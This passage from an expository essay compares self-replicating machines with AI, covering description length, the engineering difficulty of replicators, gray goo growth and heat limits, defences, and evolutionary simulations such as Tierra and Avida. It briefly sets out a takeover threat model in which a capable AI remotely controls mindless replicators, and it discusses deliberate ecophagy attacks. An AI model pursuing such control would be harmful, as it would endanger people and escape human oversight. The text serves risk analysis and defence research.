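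In the same book, Freitas and Merkle warn against describing replicators without referring to their inputs, an error they call the Fallacy of the Substrate. They mainly target people who insist that a "true" replicator must start from raw atoms, but the warning applies equally to their own comparison of a 16-bit program with a mind. They repeat an example from a 1980 NASA study, in which one conveyor belt delivers robots that are complete except for a fuse and another delivers fuses. A finished robot replicates by putting a fuse into an unfinished one. It needs hardly any instructions to do this because someone else has built 99.99 per cent of its offspring.

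They suggest detecting such cases by dividing the length of the replicator's description by the average length of its parts' descriptions. A low ratio means the surroundings hold most of the information. The robot's ratio is close to zero because its "part" is nearly a whole robot.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane estimated that a replicator might need as many as 100,000 parts. Freitas and Merkle say that inventors refuted him within three years by building mechanical replicators from about a dozen. Those machines used ready-made parts from their surroundings, so Haldane's estimate could still be right for a machine that has to make its own.

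The description of a living replicator also gets shorter when its surroundings do part of the copying. A virus has no machinery for making proteins and uses that of the cell it infects. In the 1960s the microbiologist Sol Spiegelman put the RNA of a virus, 4,500 units long, into a test tube and kept it supplied with loose units and the enzyme that copies it. Within seventy generations, strands of 220 units had taken over. At two bits a unit, the description had shrunk from 9,000 bits to 440. The new strands copied themselves very fast, but they could no longer make the enzyme or survive outside the tube.

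Minds can rely on their surroundings in the same way. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, consists of about a trillion numbers learned in training. At 8 bits each, they fill 8 × 10¹² bits, nearly seven million times the genome of *Mycoplasma genitalium*. But these numbers are more like a memory than a set of instructions for building the model, and the program that trains a model can be far shorter. A bare training program of 2,000 lines, at the 480 bits a line that Freitas and Merkle used for Windows, would take 960,000 bits, which is less than the bacterium's genome. To produce a capable model, it would also need software libraries, a building full of processors and an enormous amount of human writing. An AI may therefore look millions of times more complicated than a bacterium or slightly simpler, depending on what we assume its environment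 contains.

The table lists these lengths and the help each system requires. The figures for the language model and its training program come from the calculations above. The others come from Freitas and Merkle's survey, which includes a 1961 estimate by the engineer Marcel Golay for a machine that assembles a copy of itself from bins of parts.

| What the bits describe | Bits | What must already exist |
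|---|---|---|
| The program "1 LIST" | 16 | A Commodore PET and its BASIC interpreter |
| The one-line C program | 808 | A computer and a C compiler |
| Golay's part-picking machine | about 1,500 | Bins of finished parts |
| A bare AI training program | about 10⁶ | Processors, software libraries, human writing |
| *Mycoplasma genitalium* | 1.2 × 10⁶ | A living cell to start from and a host to feed on |
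| A human being, compressed genome | under 10⁸ | An egg cell, a mother, years of learning |
| Memories a person can recall | 1.6 × 10⁹ | A working brain |
| A trillion-parameter language model | 8 × 10¹² | Computers and software to run it |
| One bit for every synapse | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | A working brain |

### Why replicating hardware is hard to build

Friedman (1996), research director of an institute that hoped to settle space, agreed with Freitas and Merkle that replication is simpler than intelligence. In *The Space Studies Institute View on Self-Replication*, he ranked cognition and consciousness as far harder. People had assured him so often that replication was easy, because von Neumann had worked out the logic, that he asked where all the replicating machines were. He could find no researcher willing to build von Neumann's machine in hardware. Von Neumann's logic for computers had also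 looked strange at first, but by then millions of programmers used it every day.

Four years later, Toth-Fejel (2000) wrote in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* that still nobody had implemented von Neumann's first model, half a century after he described it. Some scholars called the job too simple to be worth doing, while experts in robotics laboratories seemed to agree that it was very difficult. The computer scientists Moshe Sipper and James Reggia wrote in Scientific American's *Go Forth and Replicate* that one reason most research had stayed inside computers was that researchers using simulations don't have to worry about energy or physical construction.

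Friedman thought much of the confusion came from differences in what parts a machine starts with. Replication is relatively easy if the machine can collect complex subassemblies from a warehouse shelf. A machine for settling space would have to start from minerals or chemical elements, which "increases the challenge enormously". It would have to mine and refine the materials, then shape and test every part of every tool it uses, including the tools that make the other tools.

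A replicator's closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and instructions that it can supply for itself. Nick Szabo (1994), in *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing*, explains why closure gets harder to increase as it nears 100 per cent. If a molecular assembler can make everything except one ratchet, making the ratchet may require a more elaborate arm, or extra machinery to bring in the molecules, and the assembler must then be able to make those as well. Closing the last 1 per cent might therefore create more gaps than it fills. Szabo considers it possible that no arrangement of, say, 10 million carbon atoms could copy itself in practice, because such a small machine, made of stiff diamond-like carbon, would leave the designer too little freedom. He cites Tim May's observation that counting atoms and operations is very different from designing a machine that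 works correctly through every one of perhaps trillions of physical states.

Szabo also claimed that no bacterium is self-sufficient, because each depends on the food web around it. He suggested that the simplest self-sufficient replicator is the lichen, and noted that it grows slowly. His claim about bacteria goes too far, because some bacteria and plants build themselves from simple chemicals and raw energy, as Toth-Fejel pointed out in a discussion printed in the same newsletter as Friedman's article. But Szabo's point that a self-sufficient replicator is probably slower or needs extra machinery does not depend on that claim.

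Szabo did not think replicators would necessarily be hard to design. He drew on the idea of logical depth, which is roughly the amount of computation needed to produce a thing from its shortest description. A thing with a long description can still be easy to find if many different versions of it would work. Life arose within a few hundred million years, by a process nobody understands, and Szabo took this as a hint that the chemistry of life offers very many ways to replicate. He expected computers to search through designs too complex for a human team. His argument supports the conclusions that biological kinds of replicators may be easier to find than their complexity suggests and that small diamond-like ones may not exist.

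In 2003 and 2004, Toth-Fejel led a study for NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts, with Freitas as a consultant, that tried to measure the difficulty. The Foresight Institute's *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible* reports that the team produced a preliminary design built from movable modules, and found that a useful self-replicating system would be less complex than a Pentium IV, a processor of the time. The team also wrote that trivial replication is not difficult, that autonomous replication from raw materials is "certain to be extremely difficult", and that nobody had yet made a useful replicator. If engineers routinely design processors more complex than a replicator, the length of the description is not what has held replicators back. Unlike a processor factory, a replicator must be able to make a copy of itself.

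Twenty years later, Carl Feynman proposed a machine called the Autofac in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024). It would be a metal shed about a metre on each side, weighing 50 kilograms and full of robot arms and automated machine tools. Feynman had wanted to build such a machine for forty-five years and believed it had only now become feasible. A commenter with experience of automated machining was more doubtful, and described a company that had tried for more than a decade to automate production fully. Its robotic cells could often run untouched for six hours or more, but the company still needed people there, and some cells required frequent attention.

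Self-replicating machines may be missing partly because few people needed them or would fund them, not only because they are hard to build. Managers of robotics programmes told Friedman that replication was too hard for their missions and would take too long to develop, but also that they did not need it. NASA's 1980 study had proposed a self-replicating lunar factory grown from a 100-ton "seed", and nobody funded it. Friedman recalled that forecasters in the 1960s expected a tenfold cut in the cost of reaching orbit to be easy and a millionfold improvement in electronics to be hard. By 1996 electronics had improved more than a billionfold, mostly with commercial money, and the cost of reaching orbit had not fallen. Artificial intelligence later benefited from cheap electronics and heavy commercial investment, while replicating hardware has had no comparable market.

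### Which came first

As of October 2026, AI systems that write programs, hold conversations and answer questions across most fields of knowledge are in wide use. Nobody appears to have built a general-purpose machine that copies itself from raw materials without human help. Freitas and Merkle therefore seem to have been wrong to forecast that basic multifunctional replicators could probably be built long before an AI.

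The definitions of AI and of a replicator could soften this verdict. Freitas and Merkle meant human-equivalent AI, and people still dispute whether any present system qualifies. They also count as replicators the mechanical devices of the 1950s and some LEGO robots, which did come early. But a device that clicks together prepared parts is not multifunctional. Even under the strictest definition of AI, replicators have so far shown no sign of the long lead forecast for them.

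Their other prediction, that early replicators will carry no AI, does not depend on the order. It seems safe for very small machines. Even if each of the 20 million atoms in Drexler's minimal assembler could store one bit, the machine would hold only a 400,000th of a trillion-parameter language model, and less than 1 per cent of Minsky's lowest revised estimate for a mind. A great many assemblers together could hold either the model or the mind, as Harris imagined.

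Larger replicators, however, might need AI to copy themselves. A shed or a factory has plenty of room for a computer, and the work people still do in automated machine shops may be the work that requires intelligence. In the discussion that accompanied Friedman's article, Anthony Francis said that a self-copying factory could avoid quality failures if it had "a good controlling AI or set of AIs" to check its products.

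The intelligence controlling a replicator can also be outside it, as when the replicator depends on an external transmitter. Freitas and Merkle treat the source of the instructions as a separate design choice, and either a person or a computer could send them. A very capable AI could therefore control a population of mindless replicators without being inside any of them.

Their reply holds up only in its claim that a replicator, given ready-made parts and a helpful environment, takes far fewer bits to specify than a finished mind takes to store. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that a replicator is easier to build. The record so far suggests that an autonomous replicator working from raw materials is harder to build, though unequal investment makes it hard to know how much of the difference in progress is due to difficulty.

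The remaining claim weakens one step in the runaway argument, the idea that multiplying replicators would produce machine minds as a by-product. More copies would supply hardware but not programs. The claim does not affect whether AI can improve itself, since that does not require replicators. It also does not make exponential copying less likely. Spiegelman's strands multiplied faster after losing most of their information, and computer worms spread without intelligence.

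Harris's other route, from superintelligence to nanotechnology, is also unaffected. The replicators on that route can be as simple as Freitas and Merkle expected, because the AI that designs them supplies the intelligence.

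## How fast replicating nanomachines could multiply, and what would stop them

A replicator needs no intelligence to do damage if it multiplies fast enough. Its speed depends on how long each machine takes to build a copy of itself. If a population starts with N₀ machines and doubles every T seconds, then after t seconds its size is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler estimated that a replicator's arms, tape reader, chemical processors and small computer would total less than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin. Fast enzymes process almost a million molecules a second, so he supposed that an assembler could place a million atoms a second. At that rate, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions. If every copy also replicated, the population would double 36 times in ten hours, reaching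 about 69 billion. If only the original machine could make copies, it would build just 36 in that time.

If their atoms are mostly carbon, each of those 69 billion machines weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and together they weigh 1.4 milligrams. But Drexler calculated that the machines and their copies would weigh a ton within a day and more than the Earth within two days, if the bottle of chemicals they grew in "hadn't run dry long before".

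### When the bottle runs dry

The logistic equation for growth towards a ceiling K has this solution:

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/T))

Suppose Drexler's bottle holds one gram of usable material, enough for 5 × 10¹³ machines. The population then grows as follows:

| Time | Copies without a limit | Copies with one gram of material |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 12 hours | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 8.4 × 10¹² |
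| 13 hours | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.6 × 10¹³ |
| 14 hours | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 4.8 × 10¹³ |
| 16 hours | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 5.0 × 10¹³ |

After ten hours the machines have used about a seventh of one per cent of the gram, and the two columns look the same. Four hours later they have used 97 per cent of it. Starting with a kilogram instead of a gram would delay this by only ten doublings, or less than three hours. The ceiling therefore determines the final number of machines but has little effect on how soon they reach it.

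Every copy follows the same instructions, as with the computer worms described earlier, so these calculations give limits on mass and speed but don't measure growth in complexity.

### Freitas's calculation for the whole biosphere

Soon after Joy's article appeared, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) calculated how quickly replicators could consume all life on Earth. Freitas assumed the machines would be made of diamond-like carbon, because living matter would supply them with carbon and energy, while ordinary rock has little of either. Living things weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms in total and are 23 per cent carbon, so they would yield at most 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. The smallest replicator he thought plausible has 70 million atoms and copies itself in about 100 seconds.

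In theory, the descendants of one such machine could convert the biosphere in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. This assumes that each part starts working as soon as it is ready, so that the population grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 100 seconds. If a machine has to be complete before it starts copying, the population only doubles every 100 seconds, and the conversion would take three hours.

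A copying time of 100 seconds is optimistic for a machine that can digest every kind of living matter. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes, and each kind can digest only certain foods. As Szabo suspected, a more general machine probably copies itself more slowly. Freitas considered arms that move a hundred times faster, which might cut the copying time to one second, but he thought this was probably impossible to achieve. Faster arms run hotter, and heat causes errors. A tiny force sensor that gives a false reading 0.2 per cent of the time at room temperature would do so 16 per cent of the time at 1,000 kelvins (about 730°C).

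Raw materials could also slow the machines down. Existing designs for diamond-like nanomachines contain 19 to 41 times as much sulphur as the same weight of living matter. A machine that had to wait for enough sulphur might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself. Freitas thought designers could avoid most other shortages by choosing different elements, and they could presumably use less sulphur too. Oxygen would not limit the machines, because burning the entire biosphere would use only 0.5 per cent of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

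Distance matters more, at least for an accident. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would take about a month to spread around the world from one place. From 10,000 evenly spaced places they would take six hours, and from a million places 40 minutes. Somebody would have to put them in all those places, so only a deliberate attack could avoid the month's delay.

Freitas saw the highest near-term risk in simple replicators that digest one uniform, energy-rich material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt. Cars and aircraft would carry them from place to place. He did not expect the more complex kind, which can digest everything, to arise by accident.

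### Speed and waste heat

Freitas found that waste heat was the tightest limit. Drexler had calculated in 1986 that assemblers building a slab one metre thick in a day would give off enough heat per square metre to cook hundreds of steaks. For the biosphere, Freitas used Drexler's later estimate that ordinary molecular manufacturing would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product, compared with 19 megajoules from burning a kilogram of wood.

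A planet radiates heat into space in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Freitas used this law to calculate how much heat the machines could release without warming the Earth above a chosen temperature. From that limit, he calculated how long their last doubling, which produces half of all the machines, would take. In his simplified model, the Earth is at about 8°C without the machines.

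| Earth's average temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

At normal pressure, water boils at 100°C, and above that temperature the machines can no longer use reactions in liquid water. Wood and paper can catch fire at around 230°C, which would destroy the material the machines consume.

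If machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds must keep the Earth at or below 27°C, they can multiply freely only until they weigh 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 per cent of the biosphere. At that point they release 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than a quarter of the power that the Earth absorbs from the Sun. From then on, each doubling must take twice as long as the one before, because twice as many machines must stay within the same heat limit. The final doubling takes four months, the one before it two months, the one before that one month, and so on. Freitas put the total at about seven months.

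In principle the oceans could absorb all the heat and warm by only about a hundredth of a degree. But the machines would be sitting on leaves and wood under an insulating layer of still air. Freitas estimated that consuming the biosphere over six months would make this layer about 4°C warmer at the bottom than at the top, a difference satellites could detect. In his best-known result, an outbreak slow enough to warm the Earth by only 4°C would take about 20 months. A faster outbreak would be hotter and easier to notice. A very slow one could escape thermal detection, but plants might grow back faster than the machines consumed them. Freitas estimated that the machines would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the biosphere each year to outpace regrowth.

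Freitas's figures for heat seem too large. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, the times in the table imply that the last doubling releases about 5 × 10²³ joules, which is 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter on Earth. But Drexler's estimate applies to each kilogram of finished machinery. The machines weigh at most 23 per cent as much as the biosphere, and the last doubling makes only half of them, so it should release about 6 × 10²² joules. Freitas's figure for burning the whole biosphere is only about 10²³ joules. With the smaller amount of heat, his seven months at 27°C become less than four weeks. His 20 months become a little over four, even including the slow early doublings that his figure leaves out. Freitas notes that a more realistic value for how well the Earth radiates heat would lengthen the times by about 40 per cent, but that makes up only a small part of the difference.

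### Machines in the sea, the air and the rocks

Replicators could also multiply elsewhere before attacking living things. Freitas calls a population on the sea floor "gray plankton". It could feed on methane deposits and dissolved carbon dioxide, which hold more than ten times as much carbon as the biosphere. He calculated that thermometers could reveal these machines once they weighed 20,000 tonnes worldwide, when they would have used less than a billionth of this carbon.

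In that calculation, heat moves through seawater only by conduction, so a flow of 0.005 watts per square metre makes water at the sea floor noticeably warmer than water 100 metres above it. Elsewhere in the paper, Freitas gives the Earth's natural heat flow as 0.05 watts per square metre, ten times as much. By the same reasoning, the natural flow should produce a difference of 10°C, but it does not, because seawater mixes. The colony would probably have to be much larger before anyone could detect it by its heat. Freitas also proposed sampling the sea floor directly, which does not depend on this calculation.

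"Gray dust" would float in the air, run on sunlight and take its carbon from carbon dioxide. Freitas found that ultraviolet light would destroy very small machines, so each would need a graphite shield and a radius of about 275 nanometres. Because carbon is scarce in air, collecting enough for a copy would take about 2,750 seconds. Even so, a single machine's descendants could cover the sky in two days if wind did not limit their spread. They would then shade one another, and exponential growth would stop.

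Instruments that measure sunlight could detect the dust at 1 per cent of full cover, only three and a half hours before cover was complete. Freitas suggested that better dust monitors might detect it at less than a hundred-millionth of full cover, but even that would give only about 14 hours' warning. His proposed defence is a net of carbon fibres around the whole planet, carried by flying nanorobots that cannot replicate. An 88-kilogram load from each of a million launch sites would be enough, and the net could sweep the atmosphere in a day. The loads would have to be made beforehand, which would require advanced nanotechnology.

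"Gray lichens" would build themselves from the silicon, aluminium, iron and oxygen in rock. Most rock yields little chemical energy because it is already fully oxidized, so they too would depend on sunlight. Freitas calculated that they would need at least 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere, and by then they would have converted the top centimetre of all the land on Earth. Regular soil samples would very probably reveal them long before that.

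The machines might also multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and attack, which Freitas calls malicious ecophagy. He calculated that 5 trillion drilling robots, weighing about 40 grams together, could kill a person in one second. One milligram of them would need about 60 years, so a body that could detect a milligram would have plenty of time to respond. This scenario weakens the argument from heat, because an attacker who only wants to destroy living things doesn't have to convert them into anything.

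### What Freitas's optimism depends on

Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined appeared to allow early detection and an effective defence. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) praised him for bringing numbers to the debate but rejected this conclusion. Finney argued that the long warning times depend on an estimate of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler had made that estimate for designs in which saving energy was not a priority, but machines meant to escape detection would be designed to save energy. Plants release only 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram of product might be possible in theory. Finney pointed out that at 10 megajoules, seven months becomes about three weeks. If the heat in the last doubling is also corrected as above, the machines need less than three days.

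In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Robert Bradbury (2000) defended the paper, which he had reviewed before publication. He replied that processes which waste little energy have to run slowly, and that he knew of no evidence that a machine could be both efficient and fast. He expected early nanotechnology to be less efficient than living things, because evolution has had billions of years to make them efficient. This argument is reasonable for early machines but does not apply to a mature technology, and Bradbury agreed that someone should analyse the two cases separately.

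Finney's other complaint was that Freitas treated detection as the hard part and defence as easy. Freitas did give reasons. Defenders can build up stocks beforehand, they need not spend effort on copying themselves, and breaking a machine takes fewer resources than building one. He also gave a condition for holding an outbreak steady:

mass of defenders ≥ mass of attackers × (time to destroy one attacker / time for an attacker to copy itself)

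If attackers copy themselves every 100 seconds and a defender needs 10 seconds to find and destroy one, the defenders need only a tenth of the attackers' mass. But if finding and destroying one takes an hour, the defenders need 36 times the attackers' mass.

Bradbury thought the difference between 7 and 20 months hardly mattered. If people had stockpiled weapons, they could deploy them in days or weeks, and if nobody had taken the threat seriously, even 20 months might not save them. On this view, the result depends more on preparation than on the physics of heat. By Freitas's numbers, replicators could not consume the biosphere in two hours unless they were extraordinarily efficient, but people might still be unprepared to stop a slower outbreak.

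### Five capabilities and the nanofactory

All these calculations assume that someone has built a machine that can live on its own. Whether chemistry even permits general-purpose assemblers is a separate dispute. Freitas and Merkle quote a list from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research group, of five things that gray goo would have to combine in one small package:

- Mobility, to travel through the environment.
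- A shell, to keep out ultraviolet light and unwanted chemicals.
- Control, meaning a complete set of blueprints and the computers to read them.
- Metabolism, to break down whatever chemicals it finds into simple raw materials.
- Fabrication, to turn those materials into new machines.

A factory needs fabrication, but it can stay in one place and get purified chemicals through a pipe and instructions through a cable. Chris Phoenix and Drexler built on this idea in a 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. They argued that a nanofactory, a fixed system of specialized nanoscale machines, could replace the small self-replicating machines of early nanotechnology proposals. Those proposals had relied on self-replication because one assembler would be far too slow to make anything large. The nanofactory's machines would be unable to move about, live on natural resources or change by small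 mutations, and they would stop working if removed from the factory. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, a newspaper article about the paper, Drexler (2004) described manufacturing without self-replication as simpler and more efficient.

If they are right, manufacturers have no reason to build free-living replicators, and the Center concluded that developing nanofactories carries no risk of accidentally making gray goo. Production could still grow exponentially. Drexler had calculated that a factory of this general kind could make its own mass of products in about 1,000 seconds, the same time his imaginary replicator of 1986 took to copy itself. If those products were more factories, output would double just as quickly for as long as people supplied space, power and materials.

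### Broadcast instructions and artificial vitamins

Engineers who do want machines that copy themselves can leave out something the machines would need to replicate on their own. One such design is the broadcast architecture, mentioned earlier, in which machines copy themselves only while an outside transmitter instructs them. In von Neumann's terms, the machine contains the constructor but the operator keeps the description, so a stray machine cannot replicate.

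In a vitamin architecture, the replicator instead lacks the ability to make at least one essential part. Drexler observed that rabbits must get vitamins from food because their bodies cannot make them. A replicator could likewise depend on a computer chip that only an outside factory can make. NASA-sponsored studies proposed this for industry in space, where machines would build most of their own structure and receive a small supply of sophisticated parts from Earth. The designer can then choose K, the population limit in the logistic formula. If each machine needs one chip and the operator supplies a thousand, no more than a thousand copies can exist, however much other material is available.

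Freitas and Merkle describe a system called exponential assembly that uses both methods. Robotic arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, doubling in number until the surfaces are full. The arms need parts made by a separate process, as well as power and control signals from outside.

Limiting how many copies each machine makes may not stop exponential growth. Freitas and Merkle report a calculation in which each machine makes two copies at once and then never copies itself again. After two cycles there are 7 machines, compared with 9 if the parents had kept copying, and each new generation is still twice the size of the last. A limit on the number of generations would stop the growth, but if that limit exists only in the machine's program, anyone who can edit the program can remove it. Withholding a part the machines need is harder to get around, if the part does not occur in nature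 and thieves cannot get it.

### Deliberate misuse and Joy's objection to a shield

Safe designs do not stop anyone from building dangerous ones. Freitas and Merkle concede this, and note that most technologies have both safe and dangerous forms. Explosives, for example, range from highway flares to nuclear bombs. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought gray goo would have essentially no military or commercial value but might appeal to blackmailers. It also worried about irresponsible hobbyists, since similar people already release computer viruses written by others. A nanofactory might help them, because it would provide the fabrication capability and could make components for the other four.

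Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on non-biological replicators that forage for themselves, except in computer simulations. He also wanted satellites to detect violations by monitoring the Earth's surface for unexplained heat, and a long-term research programme on defences. Phoenix and Drexler also favoured prohibiting anything that resembles a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine.

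Joy, who had already rejected Drexler's active shield, objected to these defences too. Replying to Freitas in late 2000, he wrote that any nanotechnological shield "appears to be so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it. His reaction is understandable given the most thorough shield Freitas described, in which 10²¹ nanorobots would enter every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year and spend 100 seconds inside looking for intruders. The nanorobots would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts of power, but a fault in their program could affect every living thing they visited. Finney added that such a system would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that gray goo could have destroyed the world ten times over before anyone completed it.

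Freitas and Merkle replied that attempts to block the research would fail, and would mainly slow the responsible groups who might develop defences. By late 2003 Joy himself was saying that people should "give the good guys a head start". This is a good reason to study defences, but it does not show that a shield inside every cell would be safe. Freitas preferred defenders that cannot replicate and so could not cause an outbreak of their own, but somebody would have to manufacture all 10²¹ of them before the attack began.

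## Simulated replicators and the growth of complexity

Von Neumann showed that machines above a certain threshold of complexity can build machines more complex than themselves, and Harris expected that gray goo would eventually do so. Researchers can use computer simulations to test whether a population of replicators grows more complex. Self-copying programs can evolve by natural selection through thousands of generations in little computing time. Researchers can also save every ancestor and repeat a run with one condition changed. The drawback is that a person has designed the whole simulated world, including what counts as food.

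### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray described one of the first such worlds, a simulated computer called Tierra, in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991). Its memory, the "soup", holds 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with one 80-instruction program that only reproduces. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves that much memory and copies itself there one instruction at a time. Random errors flip about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. The programs take turns using the processor, and when the soup is 80 per cent full, a "reaper" starts killing programs, mainly the oldest and those that make the most errors. Each copy takes about 813 steps, so Ray's laptop, which ran 12 million steps an hour, could produce about 15,000 offspring an hour.

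Ordinary machine code is brittle, as Drexler said designed machines are, so Ray invented a more forgiving language with only 32 instructions. Its programs find code by searching nearby for a matching pattern, much as molecules find each other by shape, instead of using an exact numerical address.

Shorter programs usually appeared within the first few million steps. In one case, a single flipped bit changed the pattern that marks the start of the copying routine into the pattern that marks the end of the program. The mutant measured its own length as 45 instructions and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine. Tierra lets programs run each other's code, so the offspring reproduced as parasites, using a neighbour's routine. Where the rules favoured short programs, parasites multiplied faster than their hosts until hosts became scarce. Then the parasites died back and the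 hosts recovered.

Some programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance to the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved a way around it. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, drove the parasites to extinction by capturing their processor time and using it to copy themselves. Later, programs of 61 instructions evolved that could reproduce only beside their relatives, and cheats of 27 instructions exploited them. Ray had programmed none of these relationships, and they expanded what the population could do. But many of these gains came from losing code. The first parasite had dropped 44 per cent of its ancestor's instructions, and the smallest self-sufficient program to evolve had only 22.

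The rule for allocating processor time strongly affected how long the programs became. Equal turns favour short programs, because they finish copying themselves sooner. In his longest runs, Ray removed this advantage by giving each program time in proportion to its length. The programs stayed near 80 instructions for at least 178 million steps, then jumped abruptly to between 400 and 800. They remained in that range except during chaotic periods when no size dominated. Ray saw no such community settle at substantially greater lengths. Two communities moved into the range from 700 to 1,400 and died soon afterwards. Programs of that length suffer roughly one error per copy, and Ray suspected that the genomes had "melted", as the error threshold would predict.

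In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, however, Standish measured the complexity of Tierra's programs in a run that did not penalize length, and found that they grew longer but no more complex. Restoring the full penalty caused evolution to reduce the ancestor to extremely simple programs, as he reported in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*.

### Loops that shrink and worms that stop growing

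Other researchers worked with cellular automata, grids of cells that change state by fixed rules, like the one von Neumann used. In 1984 Christopher Langton designed a small loop of cells with instructions circulating inside it. The instructions direct the loop to build a second loop and are then copied into it. Langton's loops make only exact copies, so they can't evolve. In 1999 Hiroki Sayama changed the rules to produce "evoloops". *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (Sayama and Nehaniv, 2024) explains that evoloops sometimes collide while reproducing, which alters their instructions. Loops that no longer work dissolve and free the space. The loops vary, compete and pass on their differences, even though the rules contain no randomness and no measure of fitness.

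Selection made evoloops smaller, because a small loop has less to build and needs less room, so it reproduces faster. In 2000 Sayama acknowledged in *Self-Replicating Worms That Increase Structural Complexity through Gene Transmission* that evolution in cellular automata had so far only changed the size of loops. Salzberg and Sayama later reported in *Heredity, Complexity, and Surprise* that loops of the same size can have many different genotypes, and that hostile environments produced a limited increase in complexity. But the number of possible genotypes grows rapidly with loop size, so a population whose loops shrink also loses most of its possible variety.

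Sayama designed his worms to avoid this. A worm reads its own shape, turns it into genes and uses them to build offspring, and worms that collide pass genes to each other. In some runs on a grid of 200 by 200 cells, the worms became longer and more branched on average, but this growth always levelled off. As the grid filled, the shape of an offspring depended more on the free space around it than on its genes, and worms accumulated genes that they had no room to express. Sayama thought this happened partly because patterns in a cellular automaton can't move aside or bend. The growth was only in body shape, and the worms acquired no new task.

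### Rewards for small steps in Avida

The clearest case of replicators gaining new functions comes from Avida, a simulated world somewhat like Tierra. In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it to study how evolution produces a complicated ability, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program, in which 15 instructions handled reproduction and the other 35 did nothing. Copying introduced an average of 0.225 mutations per offspring, and each run lasted nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction.

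A program could earn extra processing time by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The easiest functions doubled its energy supply. The hardest, EQU, marks the positions where two strings agree, and performing it multiplied the supply by 32. The language has only one logic instruction, and a program must combine at least five uses of it correctly to perform EQU. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand took 19 instructions.

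They then varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and six or seven of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

No single simpler function was essential, since EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two of them went unrewarded. EQU evolved in 34 per cent of those populations, compared with 46 per cent when all the simpler functions were rewarded, but the difference could be chance. When none of the simpler functions were rewarded, EQU never evolved, even though these populations tried more genotypes, 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million.

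In one population that the researchers traced in full, EQU appeared after 111 genetic changes. The first program to perform it had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Twenty-two of those 35 also served simpler functions. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU had disabled a simple function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that harmful mutation in the program that performed EQU, the function disappeared. Evolution can therefore get past a step that brings no benefit, or even does harm, if the right mutation happens to follow.

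Evolution fails in the plumbing example because the intermediate designs are useless, whereas the experimenters in Avida made them useful by rewarding them. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that this rigged the result. They replied that evolutionary theory says complex features build on simpler ones that are themselves useful, and that their experiment tested this claim. This is a fair reply about biology, but it leaves open who or what would provide the rewards for runaway replicators. A free-living nanomachine would evolve a mind only if each addition along the way helped it to multiply, and a simple machine surrounded by food may do best by copying itself unchanged.

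*Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* makes a related criticism of earlier work with Avida, that the programs don't interact directly and need tasks imposed from outside to keep evolution from stagnating. The list of tasks is also finite. The traced population eventually performed all nine functions, and it would not have been rewarded for performing any others.

### Replicators from random code

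Tierra and Avida both begin with a replicator that a person wrote. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) begins instead with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. The simulation treats the strings as programs in a tiny language in which only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each interaction, it joins two strings, runs them as one program, and separates them again. The programs can overwrite themselves and each other, and the simulation doesn't reward any particular result. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs arose and took over the population within 16,000 rounds.

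The researchers detected these takeovers with a measure they call high-order entropy. It is the information per byte expected from byte frequencies alone, minus the information per byte that remains after compressing the whole soup. Random bytes score about zero because they contain no patterns to compress, while a soup full of copies of one string scores high.

Suppose a single string of 64 different bytes fills the entire soup. The score rises from zero to nearly 6 bits per byte, while the number of bits needed to describe the soup falls from 67 million to 512, plus a few more for the number of copies. The score detects a takeover well, but the soup has become far simpler by description length, and neither number measures what the programs can do.

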